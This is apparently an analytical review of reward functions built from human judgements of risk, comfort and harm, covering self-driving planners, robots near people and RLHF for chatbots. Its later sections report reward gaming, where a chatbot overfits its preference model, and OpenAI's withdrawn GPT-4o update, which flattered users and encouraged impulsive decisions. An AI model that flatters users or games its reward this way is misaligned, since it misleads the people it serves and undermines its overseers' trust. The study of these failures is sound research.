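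A reward can also reproduce the peak exactly by subtracting the excess each time felt risk exceeds its highest level so far. The drive with the fright then loses 1 at the start and 7 more at the fright, for a total of 8. The agent needs to know the highest level so far. A more serious problem is that once the passenger has had a fright of 8, the agent can repeat it for the rest of the journey without further penalty.

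Whether the sum or the peak is better depends on the designer's aim. If the aim is for passengers to want to ride again, their memory of the worst moment probably matters most, while the sum matters most if the aim is to keep them from spending an hour on edge. He and colleagues suggest controlling both by lowering the average and avoiding concentrated peaks.

### Ratings of real traffic

Scripted motorway scenarios leave out pedestrians, junctions and most of what happens in a city. *Predicting Driver's Perceived Risk* (Huang, Yang and Hu, 2025) used 113 recordings of real driving, totalling 74 minutes, on a three-screen simulator. Twenty drivers held down one of five keys to show how risky each moment felt. The resulting model predicted their ratings with 87.91% accuracy.

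That figure covers only the moments at which enough drivers chose the same rating. Huang and colleagues treated the rest as unlabelled to reduce noise from individual differences. During training, they filled in some of the missing labels with the model's high-confidence predictions, but they left the disputed moments out of the final test. The test could easily omit a situation that frightens a quarter of passengers and leaves the others calm.

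Yang, Huang and Hu (2025), in *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction*, handle such differences by grouping drivers by age, gender, experience and driving style and training a separate model for each group. Their 42 participants rated about 24 minutes of video. Acceleration was significantly related to felt risk, but speed was not significant at the usual 5% level. Yang and colleagues conclude that reducing acceleration may lower perceived risk more effectively than reducing speed.

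This advice could backfire. The participants sat in front of screens and felt no acceleration. Cars also often brake because of danger ahead, and if that danger caused both the braking and the high rating, a car that braked less would frighten people more.

### A safety index for people near a robot

Measured and felt danger also differ for someone standing beside a robot. Pandey and colleagues tried to combine the two in a safety index. The index represents the person with an exponent, ρ, and a lower ρ gives a higher score at the same distance and speed.

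The experiment imitated a medical evacuation. Over an 11-metre route, a robot collected a "casualty" and carried them past a bystander to an ambulance point. Thirty-one people played casualties and 30 played bystanders, and each took part in six trials. The robot drove itself at 0.3 m/s in two trials and at 0.75 m/s in another two, and a hidden operator drove it at 0.5 m/s in the remaining two.

The average ρ was 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders. Pandey and colleagues suggest at one point that the casualties felt safer, but the casualties rated their own safety lower, at 3.9 out of 5 against the bystanders' 4.3. The lower ρ is compatible with the lower ratings because the robot drove right up to the casualties. If distance and speed alone gave a casualty an index of 0.3 and a bystander 0.8, applying the average ρ as an exponent would raise these to 0.71 and 0.81. Someone with a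 low ρ therefore feels safer than their index from distance and speed alone would suggest, but can still feel less safe than someone further away.

The fitted index correlated with a separate rating of overall safety at 0.45 for bystanders and 0.51 for casualties, accounting for about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in that rating. Pandey and colleagues don't report the same correlation with the personal exponent, ρ, left at 1 for everyone, which would show how much fitting it to each person adds. Among casualties, the index also correlated at 0.69 with feeling relaxed and at 0.54 with finding the robot predictable.

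Their conclusion that casualties felt less safe with repeated exposure is poorly supported. It rests on the average index, which fell from 0.88 in the first trial of each kind to 0.83 in the second, but the casualties' own ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11. If each person has a single ρ for all six trials, as the method seems to imply, the index can change between trials only because the robot's distance or speed changed. The fall would then mean that the robot came closer or moved faster the second time, while the people it approached were getting used to it. An agent trained on this index would learn to correct for a drop in perceived safety that its passengers didn't feel.

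### Reading safety from the body

Bodily signals could, in principle, track such changes without a questionnaire. In the quiz experiment with the Pepper robot, Akalin and colleagues tried to predict perceived safety from facial expressions and from wristband data. Using facial expressions, their two classifiers correctly labeled moments as higher or lower in perceived safety 56% and 57% of the time, not much better than chance.

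Heart rate was a misleading measure of perceived safety in that experiment. It was highest in the opening round, when the robot behaved normally and people rated their safety highest, and it declined as the session went on. Akalin and colleagues suspect that it fell because the novelty was wearing off. A reward function that favoured a low heart rate would have given the robot its lowest score for the round in which people felt safest.

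Some signals are also too slow to show which robot movement caused stress. Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots*, tested heart-rate variability with a smartwatch and rejected it because it took one to two minutes to settle after stress. An industrial arm makes dozens of movements in that time.

### Alarm at a harmless robot

People can feel more or less danger than they are actually in. In *Robot Movement Uncertainty Determines Human Discomfort in Co-worker Scenarios*, Héraïz-Bekkis, Ganesh and colleagues studied people's reactions to a robot arm that could hardly hurt them. Participants repeatedly slid a stylus across a table to a line while the arm swept a cardboard stick, padded to soften any collision, towards the path of their hand.

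The robot moved in three patterns. In the regular one, the stick reached the hand's normal path on every sweep. In the others it often stopped short by a varying amount:

| Pattern | Average closest distance to the path | How far people veered away |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0 mm | 41 mm |
| Somewhat variable | 13 mm | 53 mm |
| Highly variable | 26 mm | 60 mm |

Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues compared four explanations of people's discomfort around a robot, based on its closeness, speed, range of movement and unpredictability. People gave the robot more room when it was harder to predict, even though it came less close on average. Only unpredictability, measured as the standard deviation of the closest distances in earlier sweeps, correctly ranked the robot's movement patterns by how much room people gave it. A reward for average distance would rank these patterns in the opposite order.

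The evidence that people were uncomfortable, and not just careful, is weaker. They had been told not to bump into the robot, and leaving a wider margin around something unpredictable is sensible even for someone who feels calm. Reported anxiety correlated only weakly with veering (0.24) and did not differ significantly between the patterns. Muscle activity and pulse showed no clear trend either.

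### At ease with a faulty machine

Feeling safe near an unsafe robot is the more dangerous error, because it gives a person no reason to step back or take over. The 2017 paper *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* reports that more than half of the participants in an earlier experiment complied with a robot's odd requests, such as pouring orange juice over a plant. Those who met a faulty version had rated it less reliable and less trustworthy than others rated a working one, but low ratings were not enough to prevent compliance.

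In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Many participants who suspected a malfunction or outside interference were still likely to follow its recommendation. This happened whether the robot explained itself a little or a lot, which suggests that more explanation alone may not correct overtrust.

Neither experiment measured how safe people felt beside a physical hazard, and participants may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a laboratory. But the experiments show that people can act as if a machine were reliable when they have reason to doubt it, and a person who follows bad advice about medication could be seriously harmed.

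Because people can overtrust an agent, even a perfect model of felt safety would not account for hazards they don't notice. Suppose an agent can either slow down on black ice or keep its speed and drive so smoothly that the passenger stays relaxed. If the passenger hasn't seen the ice, a reward for felt safety would not favor slowing down. He et al. did not calibrate their ratings against actual risk, so their model can't supply the missing information. A designer needs a separate term or limit for physical safety that applies even when everyone feels fine.

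### Which models have controlled a machine

None of the models fitted to people's risk or safety ratings in these studies controlled the machine that people were rating. The driving models predicted reactions to videos in which the car's behaviour was already fixed, and Pandey and colleagues fitted their index only after the experiment. The studies therefore did not test whether an agent trained on such a model would make people feel safer.

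Hostettler and colleagues tested an industrial arm that adjusted its speed and movements to how close the operator was. Participants reported more comfort, safety and trust than with a non-adaptive arm, and both questionnaires and pupil size indicated a lower mental load. This is encouraging evidence for adaptation, but the arm responded to distance, not to a prediction of what the operator felt. The researchers recorded pupil size only to evaluate the arm.

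Some reinforcement learning for driving draws more directly on ideas about risk perception. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) builds a risk model meant to imitate how people perceive danger. Its benchmark is the planning time of a human-like driving agent trained by reinforcement learning, not passengers' reports of fear.

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) uses people's preferences to limit a safety cost instead of to set a reward. The agent maximises its return while keeping that cost below the limit, which fuzzy rules derive from the user's risk preference and the density of traffic. A cautious user can therefore get a more cautious car without anyone having to decide how to weigh fear against delay. But the limit affects how safely the car actually drives, so a user who trusts the car too much could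 choose more danger than they realise.

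## Driving scores and rewards built from human comparisons

Developers often compare planners, the programs that choose a self-driving car's path, by replaying recorded traffic and scoring the path each planner proposes. The NAVSIM benchmark scores the next four seconds of driving with the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which combines hand-written rules for safety, progress and comfort. Since 2025, several groups have compared such rules with people's choices between paths, and others have trained planners directly on human judgements.

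### Safety checks multiplied, comfort averaged

The formula is

EPDMS = product of four safety checks × weighted average of five other scores

The safety checks cover whether the car avoids causing a collision, stays on the drivable area, travels in the right direction and obeys traffic lights. The other five scores cover time to collision, progress, lane keeping, history comfort and extended comfort. Each check and score runs from 0 to 1.

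If any safety check is 0, the total is 0, however good the progress and smoothness. EPDMS therefore avoids the fault that Knox and colleagues found in most driving rewards, which scored a car that crashed halfway through its trip above one that stayed parked. Suppose for simplicity that the five weights are equal. A crash then scores 0, a parked car scores 0.8 because it fails only on progress, and a perfect drive scores 1. As a reward, the formula would still allow far too much risk, because an agent would gain on average by setting off whenever the chance of a crash within four seconds was below 20%.

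With equal weights, failing both comfort checks lowers a perfect score to 0.6, but planners may rarely fail them. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) compare five planners on an older version of the score that has a single comfort check. Progress ranged from 78.9 to 90.4 out of 100, while comfort ranged only from 99.8 to 100. All five planners may give a comfortable ride, or the check's limits may be too loose to detect an uncomfortable one, and only passengers' ratings could show which is true.

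### Why trained drivers lose points

In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated EPDMS for the recorded human drives in NAVSIM. They treat the drivers, who were trained operators, as experts, and argue that a metric aligned with expert judgement should give these drives a perfect score. EPDMS was 0.92 on the training recordings and 0.90 on the test recordings.

| Part of the score | Training recordings | Test recordings |
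|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Progress | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Lane keeping | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| History comfort | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Extended comfort | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| All other parts | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The progress score divides the distance the car covers by the distance a rule-based planner would cover in the same scene. A driver who slows down because a pedestrian might step out loses points. Lane keeping is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for more than two seconds, so a driver who moves over to pass a stopped lorry can lose the whole sub-score. With equal weights, passing the lorry with a progress score of 0.95 gives a total of 0.79, while staying behind it with a progress score of 0.6 gives 0.92.

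The drivers score 0.97 on the traffic-light check. The check multiplies the rest of the score, so even this small shortfall accounts for nearly three of the ten points they lose on the test recordings.

Low human scores don't prove that the rules are wrong, because trained drivers also make mistakes. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a different collection of recordings. They picked out stretches where human driving scored badly on such rules and asked annotators whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. The annotators judged 15.3% of 33,577 two-second windows to be failures. This suggests that the rules are usually too strict when they give a human driver a low score, but that in about one case in seven the driver did do something wrong.

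Extended comfort was about as low as progress and lane keeping, but Song and colleagues did not investigate it because, they explain, comfort is subjective and hard to judge by looking at a scene. This is reasonable for a study based on pictures, but it means nobody checked whether passengers would agree with the score.

### Pairs on which rules and people differ

Song and colleagues then built a set of 5,730 pairs of paths, 4,564 for training and 1,166 for testing. Each pair contains the human driver's path and an alternative from a large fixed collection. They chose pairs where they expected EPDMS scores to differ from people's judgments.

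In the lane pairs, one path left its lane but made good progress, and the other stayed in its lane but made less. The human usually left the lane, but the researchers added some pairs with the roles reversed so that a judge could not simply learn to prefer leaving the lane. In the progress pairs, the human made little progress, the alternative made clearly more, and the two were otherwise equal under the rules.

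The annotator preferred the human's path in 608 of the 663 lane pairs in the test set (91.7%), but in only 304 of the 503 progress pairs (60.4%). People apparently have good reasons for leaving a lane, but it is harder to tell whether someone is driving slowly out of consideration for others.

Song and colleagues trained a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to choose between the paths. The model receives three camera images, a map of the scene with each path drawn on it, the car's speed and acceleration, and the progress and lane-keeping scores. They trained it first on explanations written by GPT-5, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices.

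| Judge | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| Same vision-language model before training | 48.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.2% |
| Conventional image classifier, trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |

EPDMS did worse than chance because Song and colleagues had looked for cases where it would fail. The paths in each progress pair differ only in progress, so EPDMS always gives the one with more progress a higher score. It therefore agreed with the annotator only in the 40% of pairs where the annotator preferred that path. It could agree with people much more often on ordinary driving.

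The 76% is also slightly below the score from always choosing the human's path, which would be right in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, or 78.2%. The trained judge can't apply that rule directly, because it isn't told which path is the human's, but such a lopsided test makes it hard to tell how well it can assess traffic. Its choice also changed in 18% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the two paths.

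The researchers labelled the training pairs without having a person judge each one. For the lane pairs, they assumed that the human's path was better. For the progress pairs, they used GPT-5, which agreed with the annotator on 82% of the progress test pairs once given instructions based on the annotator's guideline.

That annotator was the paper's main author, who labelled the whole test set alone, refined the guideline while doing so and discarded pairs that seemed too ambiguous. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure rater agreement, so it is unclear how close 76% is to the best possible result.

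The researchers selected paths with perfect scores on everything except progress and lane keeping. Both paths in every pair had therefore passed the comfort checks, so comfort could not influence the result.

### Choosing which rules apply

DriveCritic only says which of two paths is better, whereas a reward function needs a number for each. Sun and colleagues keep the rules to provide that number and use a vision-language model to decide which of them matter in a given scene:

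DriveJudge score = sum of (g × w × s) / sum of (g × w)

Here s is a rule's score, w is its weight, and g is 1 if the model classifies the rule as relevant and 0 if not. There are seven rules, including one for comfort. When a lorry blocks the lane, the model should set g to 0 for lane keeping. If the other six rules have equal weights, passing the lorry then scores 0.99 and staying behind it scores 0.93, so the ranking now matches most people's preference.

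As printed, the formula averages the safety checks with the other terms instead of multiplying by them. A path that fails both collision rules but is otherwise perfect would score 5/7, or about 0.71, whereas EPDMS would give it 0. That would be dangerous if the formula were used as a reward, which is one of the uses Sun and colleagues suggest for later work.

In a test on 1,083 windows of reasonable and unreasonable human driving, DriveJudge scored a random reasonable window above a random unreasonable one 79% of the time, and EPDMS did so 58% of the time. On the pairs from Song and colleagues, DriveJudge selected the preferred path in 82.8% of cases and DriveCritic in 76.3%.

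This second comparison has a problem, because its test set may exclude every progress pair in which the annotator preferred the slower human drive. Before the comparison, Sun and colleagues removed 304 of the 1,166 test pairs as ambiguous, and there were exactly 304 such progress pairs. A measure that always picks the human's path was right in 70.5% of the remaining 862 pairs, or 608, which is also the number of lane pairs in which the annotator preferred the human. Both counts fit this explanation, though the paper doesn't describe the filter in these terms.

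In that case, the faster path is the right answer in every remaining progress pair. DriveJudge's final training used pairs filtered the same way, which may explain part of its lead. The removed pairs would have been the most useful for studying comfort, because in them someone preferred a more cautious drive even though the faster one broke none of the rules.

Another problem is that DriveJudge learns to ignore discomfort when there is a good reason for it. If annotators called a drive reasonable but it scored badly on a rule, DriveJudge's training data label that rule irrelevant. An emergency stop is reasonable, so the model learns to ignore the comfort rule, even though a passenger thrown against the seat belt is still uncomfortable. An agent trained on this score would have no incentive to stop a little more gently when it had room to.

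Judging the context made little difference to how planners ranked. Sun and colleagues scored eight planners with both DriveJudge and EPDMS. All eight scored higher under DriveJudge, but 27 of the 28 pairs were in the same order under both.

### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, uses a different method called the Rater Feedback Score. People rate a few possible paths in advance, and software scores a planner by how close its path comes to them. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *WOD-E2E*, along with a dataset of 4,021 recordings of rare situations, such as a scooter falling over or a flock of birds on the road.

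For a critical moment in a recording, trained raters pick three paths for the next five seconds, at least one of them good. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for inefficiency or for unnecessary or sudden braking. Only the braking deduction comes close to measuring comfort.

The software then compares the planner's path with each rated path at three and at five seconds:

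score = rating × 0.1^max(e − 1, 0)

The software divides the distance between the two positions along the road by one limit and the distance to the side by another, and takes the larger result as e. For a car moving at 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more, the limits are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre to the side at three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. They shrink to half these values for very slow cars. The planner gets the full rating inside these limits, which Xu and colleagues call the trust region, and the score falls quickly beyond them. The software keeps the best score among the three rated paths at each time, averages the two scores, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

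Suppose a cyclist wobbles ahead of a car moving at 12 m/s, and the raters gave 10 to a path that slows down behind the cyclist. The planner slows down less, so its car is 5 metres ahead of the rated path at three seconds and 9 metres ahead at five. Each distance is 1.25 times the limit for that time. If the other two rated paths are far away, the score is 10 × 0.1^0.25, or about 5.6. If the car were ahead by twice the limit at both times, the formula would give 1, and the floor would raise the score to 4.

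The trust region is wide compared with the distances that frighten people. In this example, a car 3.9 metres closer to the cyclist at three seconds would still score 10 at that time. When overtaking, a car could leave the cyclist almost a metre less room than the raters' path did without losing points.

The score also doesn't depend on what happens between the two times. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² for 0.75 seconds, accelerates at the same rate for 1.5 seconds, and brakes again at that rate for 0.75 seconds ends up exactly where it would have been at a constant speed. It gets the same score either way, although this braking is twice as hard as anything in the test drives by Horn and colleagues.

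Because of the floor of 4, the score doesn't show how bad a path is. A planner that exactly follows a dangerous path gets 4 even if raters gave that path 1 point. A planner also gets 4 if it turns right when all three rated paths turn left, or if it takes a sensible route that none of the rated paths covered. An agent trained on the score would have no reason to prefer the least harmful of several bad paths. The floor also makes averages hard to interpret. Poutine, the best system that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, averaged 7.99, which a planner could also reach by scoring 10 in about two-thirds of situations and 4 in the rest.

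Xu and colleagues call the score human-aligned, but they did not check it against people's ratings of planners' paths. They gave examples and showed that the score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 when they improved a planner in ways that ought to help. Poutine's developers used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, so Poutine's high score partly shows that the training worked. It is still unknown whether people would rate its driving higher.

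### Rewarding a planner for bold driving

TrajHF, a system by Li and colleagues, rewards a proposed path for being close to the path a human driver took in the same scene. The reward gives equal weight to the average distance between the paths and the distance between their end points. Although the paper's title describes the method as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), TrajHF doesn't learn a reward from comparisons, as RLHF usually does. For each scene, the planner proposes eight paths, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

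What the planner learns therefore depends on which drives the researchers choose. They used 4,489 clips from the carmaker Li Auto that show what they call aggressive driving, such as using the opposite lane to overtake. To find scenes where driving style matters, they started with moments when a driver took control from the car's software. They sorted these takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to define rules or train models that search for similar scenes.

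On 199 clips, five professional annotators then compared the planner's paths from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They judged the trained planner at least as good as the original in 75.2% of cases, compared with 65.3% for a version that had only imitated the same clips. These figures count ties as successes, so if half of the judgements had been ties, the trained planner would have won about as often as it lost. The researchers had also picked clips where the original planner clearly departed from the desired style, which left plenty of room for improvement.

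The annotators judged which path better matched the aggressive style. No one rode in the car or said which drive they would prefer as a passenger. The paper's record score of 94.0 on NAVSIM comes from a planner that was not pretrained on Li Auto's data, so the score is probably not a result of the feedback.

Takeovers are an appealing source of feedback because they take no effort to collect and come from people in a real car. Li and colleagues hope to use them to label preferences automatically. But a takeover only shows that the driver found something bad enough to act on. A driver who is uneasy but waits for the moment to pass provides no feedback, like the people in the heating studies who never touch their thermostats. Passengers in the back of a robotaxi can't take over.

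### Separate labels for preference and safety

A person may prefer one drive to another for several reasons at once. They might choose a fast drive that cuts close to another car because it arrived sooner, and a model trained on that choice may learn to reward closeness. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, therefore ask people which of two drives does the task better and, separately, whether each drive is safe.

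Their method, PreSa, trains the policy on both kinds of answer without first fitting a reward. It gives each recorded drive a score u, which is high if the policy has become more likely than a reference policy to act as in that drive, relative to the average drive. It then calculates

P(correct safety label) = 1 / (1 + e^(−y × u))

where y is 1 for a drive labelled safe and −1 for one labelled unsafe. If u is 2, the probability is 0.88 for a safe drive and 0.12 for an unsafe one. Training looks for the policy that best explains people's preferences while keeping the average of this probability above a level δ that the designer chooses. A multiplier puts more weight on safety whenever the average falls short.

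The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how to weigh speed against danger. But the limit applies to an average over recorded drives, so it can't guarantee that any particular ride will be safe.

Most of the experiments used labels computed from formulas. In a driving simulator called MetaDrive, PreSa kept the average safety cost at 0.44, where 1 is the limit, while an existing method that learns separate reward and cost models reached 1.28. PreSa's task reward was lower, however, at 0.27 against 0.39 for the existing method.

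Gong and colleagues also collected real human feedback for two tasks in a simpler driving simulator, and had people judge the trained policies without knowing which was which:

| Training method | Safe at the intersection | Safe in the U-turn |
|---|---|---|
| PreSa, with separate labels | 87% | 83% |
| One overall preference per pair | 80% | 73% |
| Separate reward and cost models | 70% | 55% |

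PreSa also did best at completing the task. The results only weakly support asking separate questions, because each method produced just 30 drives, ten in each of three training runs, and the gap between 87% and 80% is about two drives. Even the onlookers who judged the drives considered roughly one PreSa drive in seven unsafe.

### Copying a person's own driving

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) aims to learn each person's driving style, whereas TrajHF learns one style for everyone. Thirty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive through 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, including overtaking, merging and pedestrian crossings, and filled in a questionnaire about their background and habits. A network learned to match each person's questionnaire to their driving. In further training, the car received more reward the closer its actions were to those of the driver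 it was imitating.

The system also responds to remarks such as "I'm tired" or "I'm late for work". For these it uses a different reward:

reward = w₁ × safety + w₂ × efficiency + w₃ × comfort

The safety score is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The efficiency score is highest at a preferred speed. The comfort score is 1 if steering and acceleration both stay within limits and 0 otherwise. As with the temperature band in the car cabin, a slight excess scores the same as a violent one.

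A language model such as GPT-5 proposes thresholds and weights based on the remark and the scene. The comfort limits for a tired passenger therefore start from the model's estimate of what tired passengers find comfortable, although the researchers could have asked the 30 people in the project.

Wang and colleagues report that the system adapts better to instructions about style, and that participants in user studies could recognise its driving as a particular person's. Recognition is a sensible test of imitation, but it doesn't show that people would be comfortable in the car. Someone who brakes late and hard may be at ease behind the wheel but frightened as a passenger in a car that brakes the same way.

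## Rated harm and user approval as rewards for language models

Because designers can't penalise a chatbot's replies for distance or jerk, developers collect people's judgements of the replies and train a reward model to predict them. Some of these judgements come from paid raters who look for harm, and others from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Both groups can judge only what they notice, so they can miss falsehoods and harms that aren't obvious.

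### Picking the more harmful reply

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an early chatbot using people's judgments of helpfulness and harm. Paid workers talked to a language model and saw two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In others they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers largely let workers decide what "harmful" meant. They then trained a preference model on about 96,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 44,000 of harm, and used its score as the chatbot's reward.

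At an early stage, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of these judgements. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If people split in the same ratio on every pair of replies, 63% agreement would mean that about three in four preferred the more popular reply.

To see whether the chatbot was exploiting quirks of the preference model, Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They trained chatbots with one model's scores as the reward and used the other model to check them. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used as the reward gave higher scores than the other one, which suggests that the chatbot had begun to produce responses that suited that one model and not people in general. This check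 can't detect a mistake that the workers shared, because both halves would contain it.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted. A preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. Training on both kinds of comparison solved much of this problem, but a single score still does not show how much harm the chatbot may do in exchange for being useful.

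### A separate limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Workers first labelled each reply as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of replies separately on each measure. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

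Workers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they answered separate questions about each, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The driving method PreSa also has a separate question about whether a drive is safe.

A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. A cost model learns from the harm rankings, with a higher cost C for a more harmful reply. Because comparisons alone can't show whether either reply is acceptable, Dai and colleagues imagine a reply exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, give it a cost of 0, and treat every safety label as a comparison with it:

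P(reply is harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−C))

A cost of 2 means an 88% chance that the reply is harmful, and a cost of −1 means 27%. Training then looks for the chatbot with the highest average reward R among those that satisfy

average C + d ≤ 0

where the designer can make the limit stricter by raising d. In practice, the chatbot learns from R − λC. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once the chatbot is within it. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The very low and very high ones improved one quality at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

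After three rounds of training, the share of replies that workers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the new replies more helpful, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original model. The trained model therefore did not become less harmful just by refusing everything.

As in PreSa, the limit applies only to an average. If nine replies have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, and the chatbot meets the limit (with d = 0) even though the tenth reply is almost certainly harmful.

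Later methods change the limit or the way a chatbot learns to respect it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to guarantee, with high probability, that the chatbot stays within the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off while the chatbot is writing, without changing its weights. It also describes another method, RAD, that constrains the distribution of costs, which should make it harder for many mild replies to offset one terrible one. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the two-model approach to systems that also take images.

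In all of these methods, a trained model supplies the costs, so a guarantee that the average cost will stay below a limit is only as reliable as the ratings used to train that model. If raters overlook a kind of harm, the chatbot can cause it and still satisfy the guarantee.

### Many raters for each conversation

Most safety datasets use three to five raters per conversation, too few to show who disagrees with whom. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset with far more. In one part, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers recruited them from three age groups and several racial and ethnic groups. The other part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 people in India and the United States.

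The 123 raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of content policy. A single "yes" made that rater's overall judgement "unsafe". This definition is broad, since a chatbot that promotes a brand could count as unsafe for that reason alone.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters, including some who had worked suspiciously fast and some who had given every conversation the same label. Unlike the filter that removed dissenting raters of robot navigation, these criteria don't depend on agreement with the majority, but they could still exclude someone who honestly found every conversation unsafe. The remaining 104 raters gave 36,400 overall ratings, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

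An expert also labelled each of the 350 conversations, and five others checked the label. The crowd's majority disagreed with the expert label in 34% of cases. In 30% of the conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. A reward based on the crowd's majority would therefore permit many replies that Google's experts rejected. The crowd isn't necessarily wrong, because the experts also write the rating guidelines and may notice breaches of policy that bother nobody else.

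By a standard measure of reliability, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than raters in other groups did. But when Aroyo and colleagues counted the share of each group that chose its most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. The two measures can give different results because a group that calls nearly everything safe will have large majorities, even if its members rarely agree on which conversations are unsafe. The researchers also found that some demographic characteristics influenced safety ratings more than others, and they caution that part of the disagreement may come from rater error or poor task design.

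### How a majority label erases a minority

Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about a group to which 20 of the 104 raters belong. Sixteen of those 20 call the joke unsafe, as do ten of the other 84, so 25% of all raters object. The majority label is "safe", the same label the joke would get if nobody had objected.

A dataset with fewer raters would usually give the same result. With three raters picked at random, the chance that at least two object is about 16%.

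Recording the 25% instead of the majority label preserves the disagreement, but not who objects. Four in five members of the group that the first joke targets consider it unsafe, yet a different joke with 26 objectors spread evenly across all groups would get the same score.

The choice of label can change what the chatbot learns. Let the joke add 0.5 to the reward for an entertaining reply, and let the penalty equal the share of raters who object:

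| Whose objections count | Penalty | Net effect of telling the joke |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's | 0 | +0.50 |
| Everyone's, averaged | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Those of the group that objects most | 0.80 | −0.30 |

Only the last rule teaches the chatbot to leave out the joke.

Comparisons between replies have a related problem. If 60% of people prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B, the Bradley–Terry formula scores A only 0.41 points higher, which reflects the split fairly well. But the policy with the highest reward gives reply A every time, so the 40% who prefer B may never get it unless something else in training keeps the chatbot's answers varied.

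### Keeping raters apart in the model

A model can instead predict each rater's judgement separately. Aroyo and colleagues cite work by Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, who modelled individual raters on top of a shared network. This network learns what a conversation is about from everyone's ratings, so the model doesn't have to learn language again for each person. The approach improved performance on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech.

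A designer could use the separate predictions as a reward in several ways, including the harshest-group rule in the table. But better predictions of hate speech labels don't show that a chatbot trained on those predictions would offend fewer people.

Using the harshest group's rating also tends to overstate harm when each group has few raters. Suppose five groups of 20 raters all have the same underlying rate of objection, 25%. By chance, the observed rates will vary by about ten percentage points around that figure, and the highest of the five will average about 36%. A chatbot trained on the highest rate would become more cautious than any group wanted. More raters per group would reduce this error, which is a practical reason to use datasets as dense as DICES.

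Methods such as RAD don't solve this problem by themselves, because they account for how costs vary across replies but not for how objections to the joke vary across people. If the cost model has already averaged those people's judgments, a stricter limit on its output can't recover what the minority thought.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Paid raters judge replies to conversations that mean little to them, which seems a good reason to ask users as well. OpenAI did so in an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. This tendency to please users at the expense of honesty is called sycophancy.

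OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. Its training combined several reward signals and added a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI then checked the model in four main ways:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
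| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Aimed mostly at harm by malicious users |

None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk internally. Expert testers did not explicitly report it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' vague unease should outweigh good test results. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

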